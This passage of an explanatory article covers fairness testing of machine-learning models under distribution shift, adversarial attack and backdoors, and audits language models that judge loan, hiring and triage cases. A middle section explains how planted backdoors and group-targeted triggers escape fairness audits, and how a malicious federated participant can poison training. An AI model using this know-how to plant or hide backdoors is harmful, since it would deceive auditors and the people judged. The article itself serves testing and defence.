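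| Group B | Before | More defaulters of the usual kind | 200 layoffs among safe borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Flag rate | 32% | 44% | 32% |
| PPV | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 27% |

The layoffs reverse the theorem's pattern. Flag rates and PPVs stay the same, but equalized odds fails badly, with a TPR of 80% in A and 40% in B. The base-rate estimate is also wrong. Because the flag rate hasn't changed, the formula still returns 20%, and the lender would conclude that nothing had happened.

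Neither equalized odds nor demographic parity is more robust to distribution shift in general. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives general conditions under which each gap stays the same, crediting them to earlier work by Singh and colleagues. The equalized-odds gap stays the same if the distribution of records doesn't change among people with the same group and outcome. The demographic parity gap stays the same if the distribution of records doesn't change within each group, even if the outcomes do.

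Other changes can break both conditions. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or a lender may start attracting younger applicants within each group. Changes in how people record the outcome, such as heavier policing, can alter the measured error rates even if nobody behaves differently. Such changes often happen together. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 100,000 faces from photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Image style differs between the four sources, and so does the relationship between protected attributes such as sex and the features a model might predict.

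### What happened in medical imaging

Schrouff and colleagues also proposed a way to identify what has changed and tested it on a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained the model on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American test data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data.

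The method checks whether the patients differ in age and sex, whether patients of the same age and sex have different conditions, and whether patients with the same condition, age and sex have different images. It reweights the records to match age and sex for the second comparison, and condition as well for the third. Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency, and the images differed even after reweighting, so none of the conditions that would preserve a fairness result held. The method needs a labelled sample from the new site. A tester could use the same sample to measure the new gaps directly, but the method has the advantage of showing what to fix.

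A second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on data from general units and tested it on cardiac units at the same medical centre. The largest gap between age groups was about seven points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among those with worse predictions in the general units and among those with better predictions in the cardiac units. Reporting only the size of the gap would have hidden this change.

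The broadest evidence comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients by age, sex and race, and six training methods. Several of these methods closed the gaps between groups of Boston patients with little loss of accuracy. They then tested the models on X-rays from other institutions in the United States, Spain and Vietnam, where both the patients and the images differed significantly from Boston's.

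Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but the same was not reliably true of fairness. For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap at the other sites. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, to −0.50, for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. Five were negative and three were positive but weak. In the other eight combinations, the fairest model in Boston would have been a reasonable choice for the other sites.

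Models whose internal features contained less information about patients' demographics tended to be fairer at the new sites. This suggests that some of the models had used age, sex or race as a shortcut that didn't work elsewhere. A developer with no data from the new site can therefore favor models whose features contain less demographic information, but this doesn't replace testing there.

Error rates can also change for everyone at a new site. In the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, models lost up to 24% of their specificity (one minus the false positive rate) at external sites, while sensitivity (the true positive rate) stayed above 85% in most external tests. A change in base rates alone would have left specificity the same in each group, so these figures show that the assumption behind the invariance result often fails in radiology.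 They don't show that gaps between groups widened, because they are not rates by group.

More recent work aims to make the improvements last. *CIPHER* (2026) edits medical images to change patients' apparent demographics, then uses the edited versions to correct several possible sources of bias during training. On chest X-rays and images of skin lesions, it reduced gaps between groups in the area under the ROC curve under distribution shift by 8.5% to 61.6% compared with existing methods. This area is the chance that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Two groups can be equal on this measure and still have different error rates at the threshold a hospital uses, so the hospital would need to check those rates too.

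### Bounding the gap over many possible populations

A tester without data from the new population can calculate the largest gap across all populations within a chosen distance of the sample, as Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) do in *From Fragile to Certified*. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much people's records would have to change, on average, to turn one population into the other. They hold each person's group and outcome fixed and let only the rest of the record change.

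The simplest version lets every record move by at most a distance δ. Only people near the model's decision boundary can then change from flagged to unflagged or back. For the true positive rate, the largest possible gap in A's direction is

measured gap + share of A's defaulters whom the model narrowly misses + share of B's defaulters whom it narrowly flags

where "narrowly" means within δ of the boundary. If the lender's model narrowly missed 25 of A's 500 defaulters and narrowly flagged 8 of B's 200, the gap could grow from zero to 5 + 4 = 9 points. The tester repeats the calculation with the groups reversed and reports the larger result.

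The other version limits the average movement, so some records can move a long way if others stay put. The calculation first changes the decisions that widen the gap most for the least movement. Each decision matters more in a small group, because changing the decision for one defaulter moves B's true positive rate by half a percentage point but A's by only a fifth of a point. A small gap is therefore harder to guarantee when one group is small.

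To test the method, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 records from a dataset on home equity loans, trained a model and calculated its worst-case gap, repeating this 10,000 times. They compared each result with the model's gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as it should be, whereas the ordinary gap measured on 1,000 records was often too small. Because the samples came from the full dataset, the experiment is mainly evidence that the worst-case gap covers sampling error. It doesn't test the method on a population that has changed, such as next year's applicants.

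The bound also depends on δ, which a tester must choose without knowing how far the population will shift. If δ is too small, the guarantee is useless, and if it is too large, every model fails. The method excludes populations with different base rates, because it keeps each combination of group and outcome at its original share. With the fixed limit on each record, this doesn't matter for equalized odds, since the bound on error rates depends only on the records of people with the same outcome. It does matter for demographic parity, but a tester could bound the error rates this way and then apply the flag-rate formula to a range of plausible base rates.

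### Small changes to individual inputs

Adversarial tests also change records slightly, but usually to make the model wrong rather than to widen a gap. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. If a step takes the input outside a set limit, the method pulls it back. Adversarial training runs this attack during training and fits the model to the altered records.

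In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) studied what this does to gaps between men and women in the Adult income data. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks to predict whether each of 45,222 people earned more than $50,000, without giving the models anyone's sex. The attack could change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. In the table, each gap is the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

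| Model and training | Flag-rate gap, unaltered data | Flag-rate gap under attack | TPR gap under attack | Balanced accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 19.0 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 64.1% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 18.5 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 71.9% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with parity limit | 9.1 | 9.2 | −2.7 | 67.3% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 18.6 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 62.8% |
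| Neural network, adversarial | 18.3 | 18.9 | 9.9 | 74.2% |
| Neural network, adversarial with parity limit | 10.0 | 9.6 | −9.8 | 71.1% |

In the ordinary models, the attack widened the gap between how often men and women were predicted to have a high income by about five percentage points. Adversarial training reduced this increase by 86% for logistic regression and 89% for the neural network, but it left the gap on unaltered data at about 18 points. A tester who checked only whether the gap was stable under attack would have passed both adversarially trained models, although each still predicted a high income far more often for men.

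Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. In the version shown, this roughly halved the flag-rate gap under attack but lowered balanced accuracy by three to five points compared with adversarial training alone. The models were still more accurate than the ordinary ones under attack, but less accurate on unaltered data, where balanced accuracy was 69.1% instead of 76.5% for logistic regression and 74.3% instead of 78.3% for the neural network.

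The limit also reversed the TPR gap: the models identified a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. This follows from the relationship behind the signal bound, in which the flag-rate gap is a weighted average of the TPR and FPR gaps plus a part that comes from the difference in base rates. Men in this dataset are about 20 points more likely to earn over $50,000, so that part is positive for any model that is informative about women. Bringing the flag-rate gap close to zero therefore requires a negative weighted average, which means a higher TPR for women, a higher FPR, or both. The tightest limit Rivas and Frank tried cut the neural network's flag-rate gap under attack to 2.9 points and left women's TPR 22.5 points above men's. The relationship doesn't depend on an attack, so a parity limit would create the same pressure in ordinary training.

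Much of the reduction also came from levelling down. On unaltered data, the limit lowered logistic regression's flag rate by 8.4 points for men and raised it by only 1.0 point for women. The share of high earners correctly flagged fell by 15.8 points among men and rose by 4.5 points among women.

These results come from one dataset and three random seeds. The changes in the flag-rate gap were consistent across seeds, but the TPR gap varied by about five points between them, and it changed sign in only 18 of 24 comparisons as the limit tightened. Rivas and Frank did not try a parity limit without adversarial training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Their attack aimed to cause errors, and an attack aimed at widening the gap might have done more damage. An applicant also can't make small changes to every field at will. A search for small changes doesn't rule out a planted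 trigger, which may be a large and unusual pattern.

### Whether adversarial training widens gaps

Rivas and Frank cite a less encouraging earlier paper, Sooksatra and Rivas's *Adversarial training negatively affects fairness* (2021), which used the same income data and found that adversarial training could increase a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds. The newer results are consistent with this. In Rivas and Frank's logistic regressions, adversarial training stabilised the flag-rate gap but raised the average TPR gap on unaltered data from 12 to 17 points.

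One possible cause is that adversarial training changes which features a model relies on. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) discusses the standard example of telling water birds from land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, so a model can do well by using the background, but it then fails on the few photographed on land. Earlier work had found that adversarial training could make a model rely more on such misleading features, which harms the under-represented subgroup.

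Wang and colleagues found that whether adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on a misleading feature depends on the data. They analysed a simplified form of this training with one reliable feature and one misleading one. When the attack could move every feature by the same amount, the model often relied less on the misleading feature if that feature was only moderately correlated with the outcome. If the correlation was very strong, reliance fell only when the reliable feature was easier to learn. This evidence comes from linear models and simulated data, so it gives developers a reason to measure each group's error rates after adversarial training but can't predict those rates.

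Research on "robust fairness" often concerns a different kind of gap, between the classes that a model predicts, such as cats and cars in image recognition. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) measured how large a change to an image each of 22 models could provably withstand, separately for each class. Of the 17 models trained on a standard set of ten classes, 13 were weakest on cats. More robust models tended to have larger differences between their strongest and weakest classes, which Shah and colleagues present as a tension between robustness and fairness.

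The detailed figures suggest a milder reading. The model with the highest average score had a larger difference between classes than the model with the lowest (0.32 versus 0.13), but its weakest class scored 0.34, higher than the other model's strongest class at 0.17. Inequality relative to the average was also generally lower in the more robust models. These models protected cats better, although cars gained even more.

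For the lender, the classes are default and repayment, and the protected groups are A and B. Suppose an attack reverses 30% of the correct decisions about defaulters and 10% of the correct decisions about repayers, in both groups. The model is much less robust for defaulters than for repayers, yet equalized odds still holds, with a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 28% in each group. Accuracy falls to 64% in A and 69% in B, and the two figures differ only because A has more defaulters. If the attack instead worked better on A's defaulters than on B's, it could still reverse 30% of the correct decisions about defaulters overall, and the difference would show up only in separate results for each group.

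## Combining fairness tests with tests for backdoors

A model can contain a backdoor even if the gaps between groups stay the same when its population changes and when someone slightly alters its inputs. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In image recognition, a typical trigger is a small white square in one corner, which makes the model give the same label to every picture that contains it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data or editing the finished model, so the risk is greatest for organisations that buy a model or train one on other people's data.

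### Averages, every input and a single trigger

| Test | What must be true for the model to pass |
|---|---|
| Group fairness | On average, decisions differ little between groups, among everyone or among people with the same outcome |
| Robustness | Every record close to a given one gets the same decision |
| Counterfactual fairness | For every record, changing the protected attribute leaves the decision the same |
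| Backdoor | No trigger exists that produces the attacker's chosen decision when added to all or most records |

A random sample is enough to estimate an average, and one badly treated person in a thousand hardly changes that average. The other three conditions must hold for every record or every possible trigger, so a single exception is enough to violate one, and a random sample may well miss it.

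The simplest test of counterfactual fairness runs the model twice on each record, changing the protected attribute the second time. A model that doesn't take the attribute as an input always passes. The decision trees that Kamiran and Calders trained without sex as an input would have passed, despite the large gap between their predictions for men and women. Kusner and colleagues' original 2017 definition uses a causal model to also change whatever depends on the attribute. It can detect indirect effects, but the tester has to know what causes what.

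A model can also fail only the last test. If the hypothetical lender refused everybody, its flag rates would be equal and no change to any record would affect a decision. But any trigger would appear to work for an attacker who wanted refusals, because every application containing it would be refused. Testers therefore usually leave out records that already get the attacker's chosen decision.

### Why an audit on ordinary data can't reveal a trigger

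Suppose a contractor has planted a backdoor in the lender's model, so that it approves anyone whose application has a certain combination of values in six fields. If none of the 2,000 test applicants has that combination, the model makes the same decisions about them as it would without the backdoor. The confusion matrices are therefore the same with or without the backdoor, and so is every fairness measure calculated from those decisions.

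A larger sample of ordinary applications won't reveal a backdoor if the combination of values that triggers it never occurs in them. If one applicant in each group of 1,000 did have that combination, each flag rate would change by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the interval for the gap between the groups is ±4.2 points. Testing 2,000 random combinations would probably miss it too. Six fields with ten possible values each give a million combinations, so the chance of finding the right one would be about 0.2%.

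*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) demonstrated backdoors that harm only chosen groups, in models that look accurate and fair on ordinary inputs. A search for triggers that work on most people can miss these backdoors. If a trigger got all 320 of the lender's flagged applicants in group B approved, but none of the 500 in group A, it would succeed for only 39% of flagged applicants. A tester looking for triggers that succeed at least 90% of the time would miss it. Testers therefore have to search each group separately.

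### How hard each check is

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) determines how difficult some of these checks are in the worst case for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. The results concern exact answers that cover every permitted input.

Verifying counterfactual fairness, in the simple form that changes only the protected attribute, is co-NP-complete. A problem is in the class co-NP if, whenever the answer is no, a short piece of evidence can prove it. Here, the evidence is one applicant whose decision changes with the attribute. Anyone can check this by running the model twice, but proving that no such applicant exists is much harder. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and no known method solves all of those problems quickly.

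The standard check that a network's outputs stay within given bounds is also co-NP-complete. Software for that check can therefore also verify counterfactual fairness, once someone writes code to run two linked copies of the network. Individual fairness is a form of robustness, since both concern records that are close together, and testers already verify it with robustness tools.

Finding a trigger is one level harder if each part of the trigger must come from a finite list of values. Even checking that a proposed trigger works on every input is a co-NP problem, and the tester must also search over the possible triggers. Problems with this structure belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

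It follows that if the number of robustness checks grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, the checks cannot always replace the search for triggers. If they could, the hierarchy would collapse, meaning that levels most theorists believe to be different would be the same.

Some searches are still feasible. If a trigger can use only three particular fields with ten values each, the lender can try all 1,000 combinations. With twenty such fields there are 10²⁰, so the lender has to guess which to try. The theorem also doesn't show that a typical backdoor is hard to find. Wurm contrasts it with a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, which neither implies it nor follows from it. They showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

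Many search tools make the problem easier by letting each part of the trigger take any value, including values that no real input could have. Wurm constructed a case in which this makes a clean network look backdoored. For the lender, such a tool might set a yes-or-no field for home ownership to 0.5 and report a trigger that nobody could enter on an application form. Allowing impossible values may help explain why these tools often report triggers that nobody planted. Whether the unrestricted search is as hard in theory as the restricted one is an open question.

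Demographic parity doesn't fit on this ladder because it depends on a proportion. Checking it exactly would involve counting the inputs that a network flags. Wurm notes that nobody has classified this problem, and expects counting problems of this kind to be hard too. But a tester rarely needs the exact proportion, and a sample of 1,000 people per group gives a usable estimate within minutes. Sampling can't give a comparable estimate of whether a trigger exists.

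### What a successful backdoor test establishes

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) presents a test that can provide statistical evidence that no trigger of a given size, placed at the same position on every image, succeeds more than, say, 90% of the time.

The method draws five images at random and tries to prove that no single trigger would work on all five. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, it would work on all five images in at least 0.9⁵ = 59% of sets, so the proof could succeed for at most 41%. If the proof succeeds for clearly more than 41%, the tester can conclude that no such trigger exists. For one small network and one target label, this took 95 sets.

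In a simpler experiment, Pham and Sun tested 51 networks that recognise handwritten digits, with ten target labels each. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no patch of three by three pixels would make the network give the target label to all of the first 100 test images, leaving out those it got wrong or already gave that label. A patch could still work on nearly all of them. The full statistical test is stronger, but on six small networks it took from half an hour to the ten-hour limit, even at the fastest settings for most of them.

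The full test also found patches that worked at least 80% of the time on a network trained only on clean data. A working trigger is therefore a fault that needs attention, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The method also doesn't cover triggers that vary from image to image.

### Repairing three faults in the same way

Some repair methods treat unfairness, backdoors and other faults as the same kind of problem. They look for the neurons most responsible for the fault, adjust those neurons' weights and check that the network is still accurate. This avoids retraining the whole network.

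Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced one called CARE. It works in three steps:

1. Fix each neuron's output at various values, measure how much the bad behaviour changes on average, and select the most influential 10% of neurons.
2. Search for better weights for those neurons by trying many sets of weights at once and moving each set towards the best ones found so far. The search penalises both the bad behaviour and lost accuracy.
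3. Reject the repair if accuracy has fallen by more than three percentage points or the fault remains.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHARPEN, a repair method that first finds the most suspicious layers of a network and then the most suspicious neurons within them. It estimates each neuron's contribution to the output and looks for contributions that differ between faulty and normal behaviour. It then tries random changes to the weights and learns which combinations help. In the backdoor example, it compares the faulty network with a clean copy from before the attack, but a lender that bought the model would not have that copy.

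| Fault | CARE: measure and result | SHARPEN: measure and result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Largest gap between groups in the chance of a favourable prediction; down 62% on average | Divergence between the groups' distributions of predictions; down 78% on average |
| Backdoor | Share of triggered images given the attacker's label; from over 98% to below 1.5% | The same share; down 87% to almost 100%, depending on the network and attack |
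| Third fault | Share of test inputs that break a safety rule for aircraft; from 100% to below 1% | Share of adversarial images given the attacker's label; from 80% to 4% and from 70% to 0.1% |

Both methods repair only demographic parity. Sun, Chen and colleagues mention individual fairness when they describe their experiments, but their definition compares groups. Neither method is designed to equalise true or false positive rates, so neither suits a lender that has chosen equalized odds. If the lender halved its 18-point flag-rate gap and kept the same predictive signal, the signal bound would imply an error-rate gap of at least nine points.

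The two fairness percentages are not comparable because SHARPEN's measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly proportional to the square of the gap when the gap is small. The lender's flag rates of 50% for group A and 32% for group B give a divergence of 0.069. Cutting that by 78% while still flagging 50% of group A would raise group B's rate to about 41%, only halving the gap to about nine points.

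CARE's result has a different weakness because Sun, Sun and colleagues measured the gaps on artificial records, sampled as if a person's characteristics were unrelated to one another. This sampling removes most of the effect of proxies, which probably explains why their income model had a gap between men and women of only 1.3 points before repair, compared with 16 to 19 points for the census models described earlier.

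The security results also need cautious interpretation. CARE assumed that the original trigger was unknown and measured success with a reconstructed one, which may differ from the attacker's. SHARPEN's adversarial images were made to fool the unrepaired network, whereas a real attacker would make new ones for the repaired network. In SHARPEN's hardest backdoor case, the repaired network still gave about 13% of triggered images the attacker's label, and in another case the repair reduced the network's accuracy by 11%.

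Both teams also tried adjusting randomly chosen neurons. In the CARE experiments, this narrowed the fairness gaps by 74% on average, more than CARE itself did, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 points, compared with less than two for CARE, and reduced backdoor success by only 6%. In SHARPEN's tests, random changes likewise cut one measure of racial unfairness by 36% but backdoor success by less than 1%. A flag-rate gap can shrink merely because the model has lost predictive signal, so a narrower gap is weak evidence that the adjusted neurons caused the disparity.

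Both papers describe repairing each fault in a separate network, but neither reports whether a repair affected the other faults. So they give no evidence that a network repaired for parity keeps its resistance to attack, or that removing a backdoor leaves the gaps between groups unchanged.

### Poisoned contributions to fairness-aware training

Fairness corrections rely on the group labels and outcomes in the training data, so someone who can alter that data can also alter the correction. If a data supplier added 200 fake defaulters to group B in the reweighing example, the weight of each defaulter in that group would fall from 1.75 to 1.23, and the model would learn from false records of who defaults.

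The problem is harder to detect when several lenders train a model together without sharing their records. In this arrangement, called federated learning, each lender trains the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them. One participant can push the shared model towards treating groups differently while keeping its own accuracy normal, so a server that rejects only inaccurate contributions won't detect this. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche et al., 2026) cites experiments in which a single malicious participant increased the flag-rate gap by up to 90%.

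Their defence, Fairis, gives less weight to participants with larger gaps. If F is the gap in true positive rates that a participant's model has on its own data, the participant's weight is proportional to

η − F

where η is a setting slightly above 1, which ensures that nobody's weight falls to zero. Suppose three lenders have gaps of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60, and η is 1.01. The unfair lender then gets 18% of the total weight instead of a third. The server also limits the size of each contribution, because otherwise a participant could make up for a low weight by sending a larger change.

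Fairis works as a defence only when the attacker's model stands out as less fair than the honest participants' models. On credit card data from Taiwan, it reduced the attacker's weight by 20%, 41% and 54% at three strengths of attack, compared with equal weights. In each case the attacker's accuracy stayed within four points of an honest participant's. On the Adult income data, Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share of the weight in the three weaker attacks, because the honest participants' models were even more unfair on their own data.

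Trivedi and colleagues assume that participants report their gaps honestly, but even honest reports can be misleading. Suppose one lender has 99 defaulters from group A and one from group B, and flags them all, while another has one from A and 99 from B, and flags none. Each lender has a gap of zero, but together they flag 99% of A's defaulters and 1% of B's. Fairis limits a participant's influence but does not guarantee that the final model is fair, and it does not protect against a participant whose contribution looks fair on ordinary records but contains a backdoor.

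### An order of testing

Some tests take minutes and others take hours, and a repair can invalidate results that the tester already has. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of defences for machine-learning models, point out that a defence against one risk can raise or lower a model's exposure to others. The following order wastes the least work:

1. **Check the sources.** Record who supplied the data, the labels and the model. If outsiders contributed, limit each one's influence before training. Keep back some trusted records for the later tests.
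2. **Measure accuracy and group gaps.** This is quick and will eliminate some candidates before the expensive tests begin.
3. **Search for triggers, separately in each group.** If the search finds one and the lender has trusted data, retraining from scratch is safer than repairing the network, given how many triggered images still worked after some repairs.
4. **Test small changes to records, and changes to the protected attribute.** Compare the error rates of each group under attack as well as the overall rate. If adversarial training is necessary, do it now, because it can widen the gaps between groups.
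5. **Correct any remaining disparity.** Where the law allows it, changing thresholds is the least disruptive method, since it leaves the network's weights alone. Then measure every group's rates on records that played no part in training or repair.

How much the tester has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| One new threshold for everyone | Accuracy and group gaps; robustness near the new threshold; the search for triggers |
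| A separate threshold for each group | All of the above, and counterfactual fairness |
| Retraining, or any repair to the weights | Everything |
| A new population with the same model | Accuracy and group gaps; any other result that came from a sample of the old population |

Even changing the threshold affects the search for triggers. A trigger that lowers everyone's score to 0.25 gets nobody approved if the lender refuses scores above 0.20, but everybody approved if the threshold is 0.30. Separate thresholds for each group also conflict with counterfactual fairness. With thresholds of 0.30 for group A and 0.50 for group B, changing the recorded group of anyone with a score of 0.40 would change the decision.

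A joint report should give each result with its limits. The lender's tester might report that, at a threshold of 0.30, the gap in true positive rates was 0 points, plus or minus 6.6; that changing the recorded group altered none of the 2,000 decisions; and that small changes to income and debt reversed 4% of them. The tester might add that a search of every combination of values in three named fields found no trigger that got 90% of flagged applicants approved in either group. These results would not show that the model has no backdoor, because a trigger might use a fourth field or succeed only 80% of the time. The tester also should not combine the four results into one score for trustworthiness, because a small gap between groups doesn't make a working trigger less dangerous.

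## Auditing language models that make judgements about people

The tests described so far assume a model built for one task, such as predicting default. Some organisations now paste a loan application or a résumé into a general language model instead and ask for a decision. Developers train these models to handle many kinds of request, so a tester often has no recorded outcome, stable score or fixed population.

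Suppose the hypothetical lender switches to a language model that answers "approve" or "refuse". The lender will still learn which of its borrowers default, but many audits use invented applicants, who have no outcomes. A one-word answer also gives the tester no threshold to adjust. The tester can ask for a number, but the number may depend on the wording of the request. In a hospital study described below, asking one model to reason step by step raised the share of patients it put in the most urgent category from under 2% to 93%. Because the same model may assess borrowers in Texas and patients in Boston, its developer can't say in which population its rates should be equal.

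The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that group fairness criteria require clear labels and a count of each group's members. A tester can partly meet these requirements by fixing the task and the applicants.

| Criterion | What the tester needs besides the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | real applicants and their groups |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | the same, and everyone's outcome |
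| Predictive parity | the same, and the outcomes of flagged people |
| Calibration within groups | the same, and a numerical score and outcome for everyone |
| Counterfactual fairness (simple form) | two versions of each file |

Only the last works with invented applicants, which is one reason why most audits of language models use it.

### Name swaps in hiring

In a name-swap audit, the tester sends the same file twice and changes only the signal of group membership. Economists first used this method on employers. In a 2004 field experiment, résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. *What's in a Name?* (2024) was an early name-swap audit of language models.

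Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger version on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real US job postings and invented pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but with distinctively Black or White names. Each model had to act as a hiring manager for 24,024 pairs and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

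Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, the White-named candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If names had no effect, those 1,396 pairs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps are not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

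Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. That is plausible, but their study included only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause.

The average gap can also understate how often a model treats paired candidates differently. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs and chose the White-named candidate in about 1,460 of those.

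### Which criterion a name swap tests

A name swap tests a simple form of counterfactual fairness, because it compares two versions of one file. The average gap between the versions tests demographic parity only in an artificial population where both groups have the same qualifications. It doesn't show that a model meets any group criterion for real applicants.

The invented lender's original model ignores names, so it would pass a name-swap test, yet it refuses 50% of group A and 32% of group B. If the lender also refused 180 people in B whom it would have approved with names typical of A, it would refuse 50% of each group and satisfy demographic parity, but a name swap would reveal all 180 refusals. Since a name swap uses no outcomes, it also can't show whether a model makes more mistakes about one group's repayers.

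### Swapping the neighbourhood on a mortgage application

An audit can also signal race or ethnicity through an applicant's neighbourhood instead of a name. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood on real US mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had denied. They built 8,373 pairs of applications. One version in each pair kept the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other used a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Four small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, judged both versions under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

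With the basic prompt, three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications for Hispanic neighbourhoods, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to be buying in a White neighbourhood.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but a large gap in the reasons it gave for denials, which an audit of approval rates would have missed. When it denied both versions of an application from the same New York group, it gave the uninformative reason "Other" for 51% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 8% of the White ones. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, partly so that applicants know what to fix or dispute.

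Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. The next table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Comply with fair lending law | not reported here | 6.8 |
| Ignore neighbourhood demographics | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 | 3.8 |

Instructing Llama to ignore neighbourhood demographics more than halved its gap in denials but introduced a gap in the reasons it gave. In 10 of the 15 combinations of state and group, Llama now cited credit history, which the applications did not contain, more often for the minority-neighbourhood version. It had not done this under the basic prompt.

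These results may not carry over to the larger models that a lender would be more likely to buy. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They did not use each model's usual chat format either, which may have weakened the instructions.

### Testing against recorded outcomes

In an outcome-based test, the model predicts something that has already happened, and the tester compares error rates or calibration by group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, combined this with a gender swap on the same patients. They turned records from a Boston emergency department into short descriptions and asked five models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. For 9,346 patients, they also made a second version with the opposite gender and a new first name. With four prompts, this came to 374,275 evaluations.

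DeepSeek-V3.1 passed the sufficiency test but failed the swap test. At each urgency level, the shares of women and men who were later admitted or transferred, or who died, differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A given level therefore meant nearly the same thing for both sexes, which is close to sufficiency. But the swap changed the rating in 12% of pairs. The woman got the less urgent rating in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%, a ratio of 2.15. This difference was small enough to leave the admission rates at each level almost unchanged. A model could pass both tests, so no theorem makes this conflict unavoidable.

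The number of changed ratings is weaker evidence than their direction. Young and Matthews also removed the name, age and gender from every description. The two versions of each description should then be identical, apart from any gendered words left in by mistake, yet DeepSeek gave different ratings in 11.9% of pairs and Nemotron-3-Super in 63.5%. Much of the apparent sensitivity to gender may therefore be inconsistency. DeepSeek's changes no longer favoured either sex once these details were removed, which suggests the earlier tilt against women was real. Testers should always send some identical files twice to measure this inconsistency.

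A fairness instruction again had mixed effects. In Gemini-3-Flash, it cut the gap between the shares of women and men rated 1 or 2 from 2.1 percentage points to 0.6. When the swap changed a rating, the woman got the less urgent one 1.10 times as often as the man, down from 1.34. But the swap changed 11.7% of the model's ratings, the same share as before. The share of changed ratings rose from 13% to 34% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 10% to 38% in GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews interpret this increase as greater sensitivity to gender, but the instruction may instead have made the models less consistent.

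Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, can have a similar side effect. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used records of 471 homeless people to predict which of four levels of housing each would reach. The "equal opportunity" column shows the average gap between groups' true positive rates and the overall rate, and the "parity" column shows the average gap for the shares predicted to reach each level.

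| Llama model with 70 billion parameters | Accuracy | Equal opportunity | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23% | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
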